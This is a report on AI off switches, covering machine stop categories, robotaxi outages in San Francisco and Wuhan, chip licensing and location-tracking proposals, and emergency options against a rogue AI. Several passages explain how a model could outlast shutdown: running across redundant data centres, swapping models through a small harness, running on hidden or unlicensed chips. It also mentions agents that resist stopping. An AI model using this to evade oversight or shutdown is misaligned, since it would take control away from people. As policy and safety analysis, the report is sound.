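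A more serious exception is text that another program executes. Perez points out that a model asked to send an email only produces a request, which the program that controls the email account carries out. That program is ordinary software, so its owner can halt it by closing the account or cutting the connection, whatever the model writes next. But if the receiving program controls a valve or a motor, as it might, someone has to stop a machine.

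Machines are harder to stop than text writers because turning off the software leaves the physical situation as it was. A car keeps moving and a furnace stays hot. A crane still has a load hanging over the people below, and a lift stuck between floors still has passengers who need to get out.

### Safe states and stop categories

The message app is safe as soon as it is off, but a machine's safe state depends on what it is doing at the time. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX airliner in March 2019, its emergency order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing", because an aircraft is safe only on the ground.

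IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, part of a manual for robot arms, defines them. The table adds an example of a machine that each category might suit.

| Category | What the stop does | A machine it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts the power at once | A small conveyor belt, which friction halts almost immediately |
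| 1 | Brings the machine to rest under power, then cuts the power | A robot arm swinging a heavy casting, which its motors can slow down |
| 2 | Brings the machine to rest and keeps the power on | A machine that holds a part in position while a worker measures it |

A category 0 stop relies least on the machine's controls, so less can go wrong. But a large saw blade or fan keeps spinning after the power goes off. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, from a motor control manual, warns that people who enter the area while a machine is coasting down could die. A category 1 stop can use the motor as a brake, which usually halts a heavy machine sooner, but the controls have to keep working until the machine stops.

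The motor maker JVL explains that an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1 and must override every other function. The machine's builder chooses between the two after assessing the risks. One good reason to exclude category 2 stops is that they leave the motors powered, so a fault in the controls could set the machine moving again. A robot arm holding something heavy would sag if it simply lost power, so many arms have brakes that clamp shut when the current stops.

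None of the three categories suits a walking robot well. A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls if it loses power, perhaps onto the person who pressed the button. With a category 1 stop, it could crouch or sit before the power goes off, but this requires time and clear floor space. With a category 2 stop, it could remain standing, but only while its balancing software keeps running. The builder could separate that software from the AI that chooses the robot's tasks, so that a stop button halts the AI and leaves the robot standing.

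Standards have only begun to deal with this problem. In 2025, ISO, the international standards body, published a new edition of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. It was then still drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for mobile robots that have to balance actively.

A machine can also leave its safe state after it has stopped. Perez recounts how, on 5 July 2013, a railway engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil for the night on a slope in Quebec, about seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to keep up their pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. With the locomotive off, the air pressure leaked away,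 and just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the town centre, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

The firefighters had used the locomotive's off switch correctly, but the locomotive was also holding the train in place. Canada's transport ministry responded with rules about how railways must secure a stopped train. An AI system that runs a machine may also have a function that isn't obvious, such as keeping a pump running or a door shut. Before fitting an off switch, its builder has to find out what depends on the software and provide another way to keep it running or in place.

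### Why the stop has to be local

A car needs distance to stop, and a late command uses up some of that distance. If v is the car's speed, t the delay before the brakes come on and a the rate at which they slow it down, then

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

A car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 22.5 metres to stop once the brakes come on, plus 15 metres for each second of delay before braking. The table shows what happens if someone steps into the road 30 metres ahead.

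| Delay before braking | Stopping distance | Speed when the car reaches the person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 m | Stops 7.5 m short |
| 0.5 seconds | 30 m | Stops with no room to spare |
| 1 second | 37.5 m | 31 km/h |
| 2 seconds | 52.5 m | 54 km/h |

Half a second of delay uses up the whole margin. With a two-second delay, the car hits the person at full speed because it hasn't started to brake. At 30 metres per second, roughly freeway speed, the car needs 90 metres to brake and another 30 for each second of delay.

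A car can't wait for a remote server to make this kind of stop. It would have to send its camera footage to the server, the server or a person would have to decide whether to brake, and the command would have to travel back. If the network took a tenth of a second each way, the car would cover three metres before any decision was made. A remote worker might need several seconds to understand the scene, and in a tunnel the command might never arrive. The sensors, the program that decides to brake and the brakes therefore all have to be on the car. The same goes for a robot arm working beside a person.

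A remote command is still useful when the danger is less immediate. It can end a car's trip or keep a whole fleet off the road during a storm. But the car itself has to determine how to carry out the command safely in the traffic around it.

### Driverless cars that stop in the road

A driverless car also needs a planned response for when it can't continue, since nobody inside is expected to take the wheel. The engineering association SAE calls the goal a *minimal risk condition* in J3016, its standard defining levels of driving automation. This is a stable, stopped condition that makes a crash less likely. At level 3, a human has to be ready to take over, while a level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help.

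The term doesn't set a minimum for how safe the stopping place must be. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* describes a four-year effort to add one. Smith thinks a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it waits for remote help by pausing in a busy lane, where a human driver wouldn't.

Smith was responding to events in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Alphabet's driverless taxi company, Waymo, operates there. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They had little trouble for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. the number of requests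 began to rise far above its usual level, and some cars sat waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Waymo (2026) later told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo adds that congestion or other drivers caused some of the stops, rather than dark traffic lights.

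The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counts at least 63 retrievals, which fits Waymo's figures, since 63 is just under 4% of 1,593. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure is probably the number of stops, because only 829 cars were there.

Even the few badly placed cars caused serious trouble. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that in at least one case emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold.

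Remote help can fail suddenly as requests increase. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every 20 minutes of driving, and staff can answer 30 requests a minute. If all the cars are moving, they send 40 requests a minute, so a queue forms. Waiting cars don't send new requests, so the queue stops growing once 200 cars are waiting and 600 are driving. By then each car waits almost seven minutes for an answer. If the cars asked half as often, they would send only 20 requests a minute, and hardly any would wait.

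Nobody outside Waymo can do this calculation with real figures, because the company declined to tell the city's supervisors its ratio of remote operators to cars. Its main remedy is to reduce the number of requests. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars enough information to cross more junctions without sending a request. It has also set up an alert for staff when requests suddenly increase.

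Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes two engineers who want regulators to do more. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to ensure that companies have backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University wants companies to prove that their cars could handle an earthquake. An earthquake might take down the phone network as well as the traffic lights, and the cars then couldn't reach remote staff, however many there were.

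Something similar may have happened in Wuhan, China. On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads and couldn't move. The police blamed a "system failure", and a traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" stop wherever they were. The stoppage is well documented, but this explanation is unconfirmed. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that Baidu had still not published the cause.

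The police reported no injuries, although Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions videos in which other vehicles had rear-ended stopped cars. The doors could open, but some passengers did not want to step into heavy traffic and called the police. One passenger quoted by FintecDaily saw a message on the car's screen that help would arrive in five minutes. After waiting ten, the passenger pressed the SOS button, and customer service said the network had failed. Others reportedly spent nearly two hours in their cars.

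If the cars did lose their connection, they may have done what Baidu programmed them to do. Stopping in place can be reasonable for one car with a broken sensor on a quiet street, but it is much more dangerous when a hundred cars do it at once on main roads. Cars in a fleet often share software and servers, so they can all fail at the same time, which human drivers almost never do.

The Chinese government responded by suspending new robotaxi licences, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). Baidu's cars stayed off Wuhan's roads for about four months and then returned only to some outlying districts. A mandatory national standard, which reached its final draft in June, would require a driverless car to use its own systems to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance. That may not be enough, because the cars in Wuhan could have used their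 own systems to stop where they were. The standard would also have to require cars to reach a safer place if they still can, which is close to the minimum Smith wants.

If a regulator used an off switch to stop every car in a fleet instantly, the result would be much like what happened in Wuhan. When Waymo suspended its service in San Francisco, it instead directed the cars to pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in waves.

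A narrower order can avoid stopping cars in traffic. In November 2026, California regulators called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Cars need the most distance to brake on freeways, and a stopped car is in the most danger there. A company can keep its cars off freeways when it plans each route.

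### Four patterns of stopping

People had to solve many of these problems long before driverless cars existed. Perez distinguishes four patterns of stopping and illustrates them with an escalator, a process plant, a railway and AI agents.

An escalator is the simplest to stop, because anyone may press the button and doing so usually makes riders safer. But the button only helps if someone presses it, and no passing rider did in the fatal accident at Davis station in February 2026. Boston's transit authority then ran a campaign to remind people to use the buttons. In July the same escalator trapped a second person, and someone pressed the stop button within about two minutes. Two accidents can't prove that the campaign made the difference.

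Making the button more prominent also makes pranks more likely. A needless emergency stop can be dangerous because it is abrupt and can throw riders off balance, whereas an ordinary stop slows the escalator gently. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons for fear of pranksters. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. The maker of a delivery robot faces the same choice, since a large red button will attract teenagers looking for a prank as well as people in danger.

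Operators of a process plant, such as a refinery, must also stop things in the right order. The plant holds material that may be hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction, so an abrupt halt can cause an explosion or leak. Engineers plan the sequence in advance and automate much of it, with sensors that trigger shutdown valves when a reading crosses a set limit. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards its safe state.

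Order matters for fleets of cars too. Smith noticed in pictures from San Francisco that some Waymo cars were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. This is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

Even a well-planned shutdown sequence can't begin until someone recognises the danger. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms showed high pressure, but the staff blamed a familiar problem with water in the pipes. The real cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. OpenAI's staff also had a familiar explanation for the alarm on 27 June 2026, and let their hacking test continue.

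Attackers can target the shutdown system itself. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software that could reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. If a plant used an AI agent to run its equipment, it would need to deny the agent access to those controllers.

On a railway, a stopped train endangers the one behind it. In 1898, if a train on London's Metropolitan Railway stopped on the line, the guard had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and clip small explosive charges to the rail. If a following train set them off, its driver had to stop. This rule was meant to prevent rear-end collisions, the same kind of accident reported on the road in Wuhan.

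If no further signal followed the explosion, the train driver had to assume danger. A driverless car that stops when it loses its connection follows much the same principle. The principle works better on a railway, where signals normally let only one train at a time into each stretch of line. Nothing keeps other vehicles away from a car that stops on a city road, so a car that loses its connection has to leave the lane before it can stop safely.

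Railways also limited what passengers could do. On current London trains, pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. This depends on passengers knowing that someone has heard them. At Holland Park station in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out of the ends of the carriages onto the track. Passengers in a driverless car need the same assurance, because they can't see a driver react.

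AI agents combine all of these difficulties and may also resist being stopped. Stopping one completely may require steps in a certain order, like a plant shutdown, and cooperation between several organisations, like a railway stop. Perez adds that the developer, the business using the agent and the company supplying its computers may each be able to stop only part of the system.

The opposite problem is an agent that obeys too readily. Perez describes a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights on the orders of a stranger who had changed their display name to match the owner's. Requiring stop commands to be signed would have prevented this, but a stop button on a machine usually shouldn't require proof of identity, because the person closest to the danger may be a passer-by with no time to log in.

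One of Perez's hypothetical cases shows why a machine run by an agent may need both kinds of control. The agent lets an internet-connected oven overheat, and the only person at home is a child who has no account and doesn't understand the system. The parents could revoke the agent's access from their phones, but the oven might keep heating at the last temperature it received. A switch on the kitchen wall would let the child turn the oven off without a password, as long as the switch cuts the power directly rather than sending the agent a request.

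## Switches in chips, data centres and networks

Every AI model needs electricity and chips, and most need a network, so whoever controls these can stop a model without its developer's help. Switches on these resources come closest to a single command that stops all AI. They are also the least selective, because many other services use the same chips and cables.

### From one chip to a whole network

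Feldgoise and colleagues sort off switches by *intervention level*, the layer of equipment or software where the stop happens. At each level, somebody has technical control and can use it narrowly or broadly. For example, a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the entire building, and a network operator can block one internet address or cut the connections between many. The table applies this idea to six actions.

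| Action | Who controls it | What else stops |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect one chip or server | The data centre's operator | Other jobs on the same machine |
| Cut power to a data centre | The operator or the electricity company | Every customer's programs in the building, perhaps including a hospital's records |
| Block one internet address | A network operator, or the site under attack | Access for anyone else who shares the address |
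| Cut links between many networks | Several internet providers | All ordinary traffic on those links |
| Stop renewing chip licences (proposed) | Whoever holds the signing key | All other work on those chips |
| Shut down the internet | No single organisation | Payments, traffic control and much else |

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, says in USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that stopping AI in a single building "could be trivially easy", since someone could just pull the plug.

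Cutting power to one data centre may not stop a model that runs at several. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) points out that data centres also have backup systems to preserve the work during an outage. Suppose a company runs a model in five equal data centres, each at 75% of its capacity. If one loses power, the other four can handle 107% of the normal load, so users might notice nothing. If two lose power, the remaining three could still handle 80%. Engineers build in this redundancy to survive fires and floods, but it also keeps the model running when someone tries to switch it off. Whoever orders the stop has to reach all five sites, or the company that manages them.

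An agent can also change models. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that an agent's *harness*, the program that connects a model to its tools and memory, may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can run anywhere on the internet. If one company cuts it off, the harness can connect to another company's model. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that the agent stops. Even that wouldn't stop a harness running on the same computer as an open-weight model, because neither would need a connection, but a switch in the computer's chip would stop both.

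### An operating licence for chips

The best-known design for such a switch comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Every high-performance AI chip for data centres would contain a security module, which would block the chip unless it had up-to-date software and, where the rules required one, a valid *operating licence*. The manufacturer or a regulator would issue the licence and renew it periodically, and could turn the chip off by letting the licence expire.

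Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes how one version of the cycle would work:

1. The manufacturer builds a *public key* into the chip. The chip can use this number to check the issuer's signature but not to forge one. The issuer keeps the matching private key.
2. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the issuer, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence for that random number and sends it back.
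4. The chip checks the signature and the number, then adds to its usage allowance. An old licence won't work, because it carries a different number.
5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. When none is left, the chip stops, and the allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power.

Petrie's design has the chip request permission because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip whose owner has hidden it, shielded it and taken it offline. Such a chip would use up its allowance without receiving any signal.

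The allowance counts operations instead of days, so the chip needs no clock that its owner could set back. But a licence meant to cover one day at full speed would last two days at half speed, so the issuer couldn't be sure when a hidden chip would stop.

Like software licences, chip licences have to outlast a network failure. Petrie suggests a period of days, which makes them slow in an emergency. The actions that Hugging Face recovered from the July attack span about four and a half days. If OpenAI's chips had just received seven-day licences when the attack began, an immediate decision to stop renewing them might have changed nothing. Cutting the power is much faster for chips in a known building, so licences are more useful against chips that nobody can find.

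A licence also controls the whole chip, whatever model is running on it. If a laboratory uses the same chips for a dangerous agent and a weather forecast, withholding the licence stops both. CNAS suggests, as a partial remedy, that users prove certain facts about their work, such as how much computing it took, without revealing the data. An issuer could then refuse renewal only to users who failed or declined the check.

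### The hardware available now

Much of the technology already exists. According to CNAS, chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia have many of the necessary features. Apple uses them to block unauthorised apps on iPhones, Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and some commercial hardware needs a licence to operate.

But manufacturers generally didn't design these features to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden them. If they started now, they would finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. In the meantime, CNAS proposes a simpler licence that manufacturers could add to exported chips through a software update, followed by chips that visibly show tampering, so that inspectors would need to visit only occasionally.

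To resist tampering, Petrie proposes putting thousands of separate security blocks on each chip, each controlling a small but essential function. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the functions beside them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The design is still only on paper. Anyone who stole the private key could license every chip that relied on it, so Petrie would require several parties to sign together.

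Barnett and colleagues were less optimistic than CNAS about the chips. In 2025 they rated controls built into hardware lowest for readiness and data-centre controls highest. The two assessments can both be right, because a feature that reliably keeps unauthorised apps off a phone may fail against a government with a laboratory.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sells some related tools. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that in September Nvidia launched Sentry, which works at the hardware level to monitor agents and quarantine any that leave their boundaries. IT Brew presents Sentry as protection for a company's own systems, whereas an operating licence would have to work even when the chip's owner wanted to keep the chip running.

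### What the US tracking bill requires

US lawmakers have so far focused on locating chips. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require high-performance AI chips to have a security mechanism before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A House committee passed a version in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that that version would have the Commerce Department require location checks, make manufacturers report credible information about diverted chips, and order a study of further safeguards.

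The bill is not yet law, but The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

Even if the bill passes, the government could only learn where a chip is. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that nobody could use the system to disable a diverted chip. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who once designed chips as a physicist, had wanted rules that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters. He now plans to propose next year that each advanced chip be required to verify its licence before connecting.

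The bill would accept inspections, sworn declarations or an electronic check. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a popular form of electronic check, which measures how long a chip takes to answer. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with its own key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so

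greatest possible distance ≈ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a server in Singapore gets the chip's reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Feldgoise and colleagues' guide, concluded this year that the best system would combine such checks with a few physical inspections.

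### What Nvidia and other critics object to

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March as new, untested and possibly unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could comply, though they put nothing in writing and the company hasn't confirmed it. Since December 2025, Nvidia has also offered a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, that can report which country a customer's chips are in. The claim that location checks are unworkable therefore looks weak, although a tool for willing customers doesn't have to withstand smugglers' attempts to evade it.

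Nvidia has also questioned the need for tracking. In October it called the diversion of controlled American products insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries, and traced the ownership of one company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips. That figure suggests a substantial trade, even if most of China's computing power comes from elsewhere.

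Some critics fear that tracking software would become a way to spy on customers or shut them down. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, replies that a location check would show only a chip's approximate region and nothing about the models or data on it. Chip operators already collect more revealing information, such as power use.

The reply doesn't apply to an operating licence, which is designed to shut chips down. Castro (2024) argued in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* that these mechanisms would raise costs for American chipmakers and make users at home and abroad worry that Washington could turn off their computing. Foreign customers have had more reason to worry since the June order against Anthropic.

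Nvidia has recently softened its position on tracking chips. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that on 30 November the company said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its chip-location technology.

### Which chips the command would miss

Suppose the United States and its allies required an operating licence in every new data-centre AI chip. The table compares the reach of this requirement with that of cutting power.

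| Where the AI runs | Cutting power at the data centre | Withholding chip licences |
|---|---|---|
| A company's main and backup sites | Works only if all of them lose power | Works if all their chips need licences |
| Chips sold before the rule | Works if someone finds them | Fails unless a software update added a licence |
| New chips that smugglers have hidden | Works if someone finds them | Works when the allowance runs out |
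| Chips made in China | Needs China's cooperation | Fails unless China joins |
| Phones and laptops | Fails | Fails, because the rule covers data-centre chips |

Older chips would supply a smaller share of AI computing power as companies bought new ones. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that this computing power would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, chips from before the rule would supply about 10% of the total two years after it took effect. But that 10% would equal all the AI computing power in the world when the rule began, so it could still run every model that existed then, and newer ones small enough to fit.

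Phones and laptops are harder to include. CNAS wants to use its mechanisms mainly on data-centre chips, with at most limited versions on consumer graphics chips. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of restrictions on consumer computers as low. A licence on every phone would also give whoever held the key control over an enormous number of harmless devices.

A few countries could do a great deal to get switches into new data-centre chips. CNAS wrote in 2024 that a small number of allies made up the supply chain for the most advanced chips, and recommended talks with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan in particular. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors in 2023. CSIS reports an allegation that China's Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. If TSMC fitted every AI chip with a security module, chips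 obtained this way would need licences too.

An agreement among American allies to require off switches in chips wouldn't cover chips from Chinese factories. CSET finds that Chinese companies are steadily gaining market share in chipmaking tools, though they remain weak in lithography, which prints the circuit patterns. As China's factories improve, the agreement will cover less of the world's chip supply.

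All the major chip-making states would therefore have to take part. If one stayed out, buyers who did not want a foreign off switch could order from its factories. Chipmakers inside the agreement would lose sales and press their governments to abandon it. Each government thus has a reason to wait until the others have committed. The governments could at least check on one another, because Barnett and colleagues count only dozens of highly advanced chip plants, and satellites or electricity monitoring could confirm that a plant had shut down.

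### Whether the most capable models can hide

Supporters of hardware controls reply that a switch doesn't need to reach every chip, because the most capable models need large concentrations of computing power, which governments can locate. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* quotes a 2024 paper by academic and industry researchers that calls AI computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". HotHardware expects new models to need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A site with that many chips is hard to conceal because it needs a lot of electricity, cooling and construction.

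The argument is strong for training a new model or serving one to millions of people, but much weaker for running a single copy. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 1.4 terabytes of weights would fit on 18 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. A typical server contains eight H100s, so three servers would be enough, and they would fit in a cabinet in an ordinary office building.

Petrie's design is mainly meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. Someone who unlocked 9,000 could still run 500 copies of K3.1 Pro. Hardware controls can limit how many copies an escaped model or a criminal group runs, and could prevent a secret project from training a more capable model. They can't ensure that no copy is running anywhere.

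### Last-resort measures

Barnett and colleagues also list measures for an emergency in which a dangerous AI system is already loose. Responders would first have to find the machines it runs on, for instance by tracing its internet addresses. They could slow its spread by having cloud companies, banks and online job markets verify that their customers are human. Stock exchanges and power grids would need circuit breakers so that a failure in one part didn't bring down the rest.

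Shutting the system down would be fairly straightforward if it ran only in data centres, but Barnett and colleagues aren't sure anyone could stop it if it had spread to personal computers. They mention shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics with electromagnetic weapons, and using cyberweapons on a vast scale, but only as subjects for research.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI system that had spread worldwide and threatened a catastrophe. One option is to shut down the internet, which the government could attempt in three ways.

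One way to shut down most of the internet is to interfere with routing. Networks constantly announce which addresses they can reach, and if the largest providers all withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of those providers are probably outside the United States, and other networks' monitoring systems might automatically reverse the change. A capable AI system might also find routes through smaller networks.

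The government could instead target the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its 13 root servers have their headquarters in the United States, so Vermeer considers this more practical. However, other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI system could also skip the directory and use numerical addresses directly, so people would lose the internet sooner than the AI system did.

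Physically cutting connections would be harder to evade but much harder to carry out. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private and satellite links would remain. All three methods would leave existing copies of the AI system running, and people would have to find and shut them down without the internet.

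Vermeer also considers detonating nuclear weapons high above the ground, because the electromagnetic pulse can destroy electronics. One detonation would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings might shield many of the computers inside, and the damage to power grids could hurt people more than the AI system. Other nuclear powers could mistake the launches for an attack and retaliate.

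The last option is to send out other AI programs, either to use up the computing power that the rogue system needs or to find and delete its copies. They would do less damage to infrastructure, and the government could run them on entire data centres while the rogue system had to steal its computing power. But nobody knows whether they would work, and they might need so much independence to defeat a capable rogue system that people lost control of them too.

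Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on preventing such an emergency and planning for one together. With plans in place, many countries could carry out local shutdowns at the same time, which would do less damage than a global one. They would need to agree beforehand which data centres to cut off first and how to reach the operators if the internet was down.

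## What an off switch can itself break

Shutting down the internet to stop a rogue AI system would do great damage, but an off switch that shuts down much less can also do harm. Someone may use it when nothing is wrong, a justified stop may take away a service that other people depend on, and an attacker or an official may use the switch for their own purposes.

### False stops, dependence and misuse

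If real emergencies are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose a company's monitor checks 100,000 agent sessions a day and wrongly flags one in a million, which produces a false alarm about every ten days. If the company has a real emergency once in ten years, it will get about 365 false alarms for each real one. It could tolerate pausing a single session after every alarm, but not withdrawing the whole model.

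A false stop does more harm when the only available measure is broad. The think tank CEPA argues that the June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models ended up hurting the people who defend against cyberattacks. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of proportionate remedies and of a standard process for judging a model's risks.

Even a justified stop disrupts the work of people who rely on the system. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that smaller companies are likely to depend on the same few leading models, which puts them at greater risk. Companies that share a model would all lose it at once. If one pharmacy's ordering system fails, its customers can go to another pharmacy, but that doesn't help if both rely on the model that was stopped.

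Officials could also use an off switch to silence a service or punish a company. In 2010, US lawmakers considered an "internet kill switch" for severe emergencies. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* says they dropped the idea partly because it could threaten free speech and create a single point of failure. In June, some people suspected a political motive behind the order against Anthropic. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order against the company, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. This doesn't prove the order was a punishment, since Amazon had also reported a real jailbreak.

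### A test of whether a switch is worth having

One way to weigh these costs is to compare them with the harm that the switch prevents. A switch is worth having when

p × q × H > s × C + a × L

On the left, p is the chance in a given year of an incident that needs the switch, q is the chance that the switch works, and H is the harm it then avoids. On the right, s is the number of false stops a year and C is the harm each one causes. The yearly chance that someone uses the switch maliciously is a, and L is the resulting loss. H should be net of the disruption that a justified stop causes, so if many people depend on a system, H is lower, and C and L are higher.

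The table applies the test to two imaginary systems, with invented numbers. One is a text tool that drafts letters for a few hundred offices. The other is a fleet of 10,000 driverless cars with a switch that halts all of them wherever they are.

| | Text tool | Vehicle fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an incident, p | 2% | 5% |
| Chance the switch works, q | 90% | 80% |
| Harm avoided, H | $1 million | $500 million |
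| **Expected benefit, p × q × H** | **$18,000** | **$20 million** |
| False stops a year, s | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Cost of each, C | $10,000 | $5 million |
| **Cost of false stops, s × C** | **$5,000** | **$1 million** |
| Chance of hostile use, a | 0.1% | 1% |
| Loss from hostile use, L | $200,000 | $3 billion |
| **Expected loss from hostile use, a × L** | **$200** | **$30 million** |
| Worth having? | Yes | No |

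For the text tool, the result depends mainly on false stops. Hostile use hardly matters, because an attacker who controlled the switch could only interrupt some letters. The switch is worth having if it causes fewer than about 1.8 false stops a year.

For the fleet, the result depends mainly on hostile use. The switch would fail the test even if the operator eliminated false stops. It would pass only if the chance of hostile use were below about 0.63% a year, or once in roughly 160 years. But the operator could also change the command so that cars park out of traffic. If this cut the loss from hostile use to $600 million, the total cost would be $7 million a year, well below the benefit.

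Five years of records from a fleet are too few to measure a once-in-160-years risk, so the test is more useful for finding which number matters most than for giving a precise answer. For the most capable models, H could be so large that even a small p outweighs all the switch's drawbacks. People who agree on everything else could then disagree about the switch because they differ on how likely a catastrophe is, or whether the switch would work during one.

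### The Clipper Chip comparison

The main security objection to the AI Kill Switch Act is that a compulsory switch would make hostile use more likely. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* calls such a switch a backdoor, a weakness that engineers build in deliberately and attackers will try to exploit. Companies are putting AI agents into banking, power grids and water systems, so an attacker who took over the switch could disrupt all of these.

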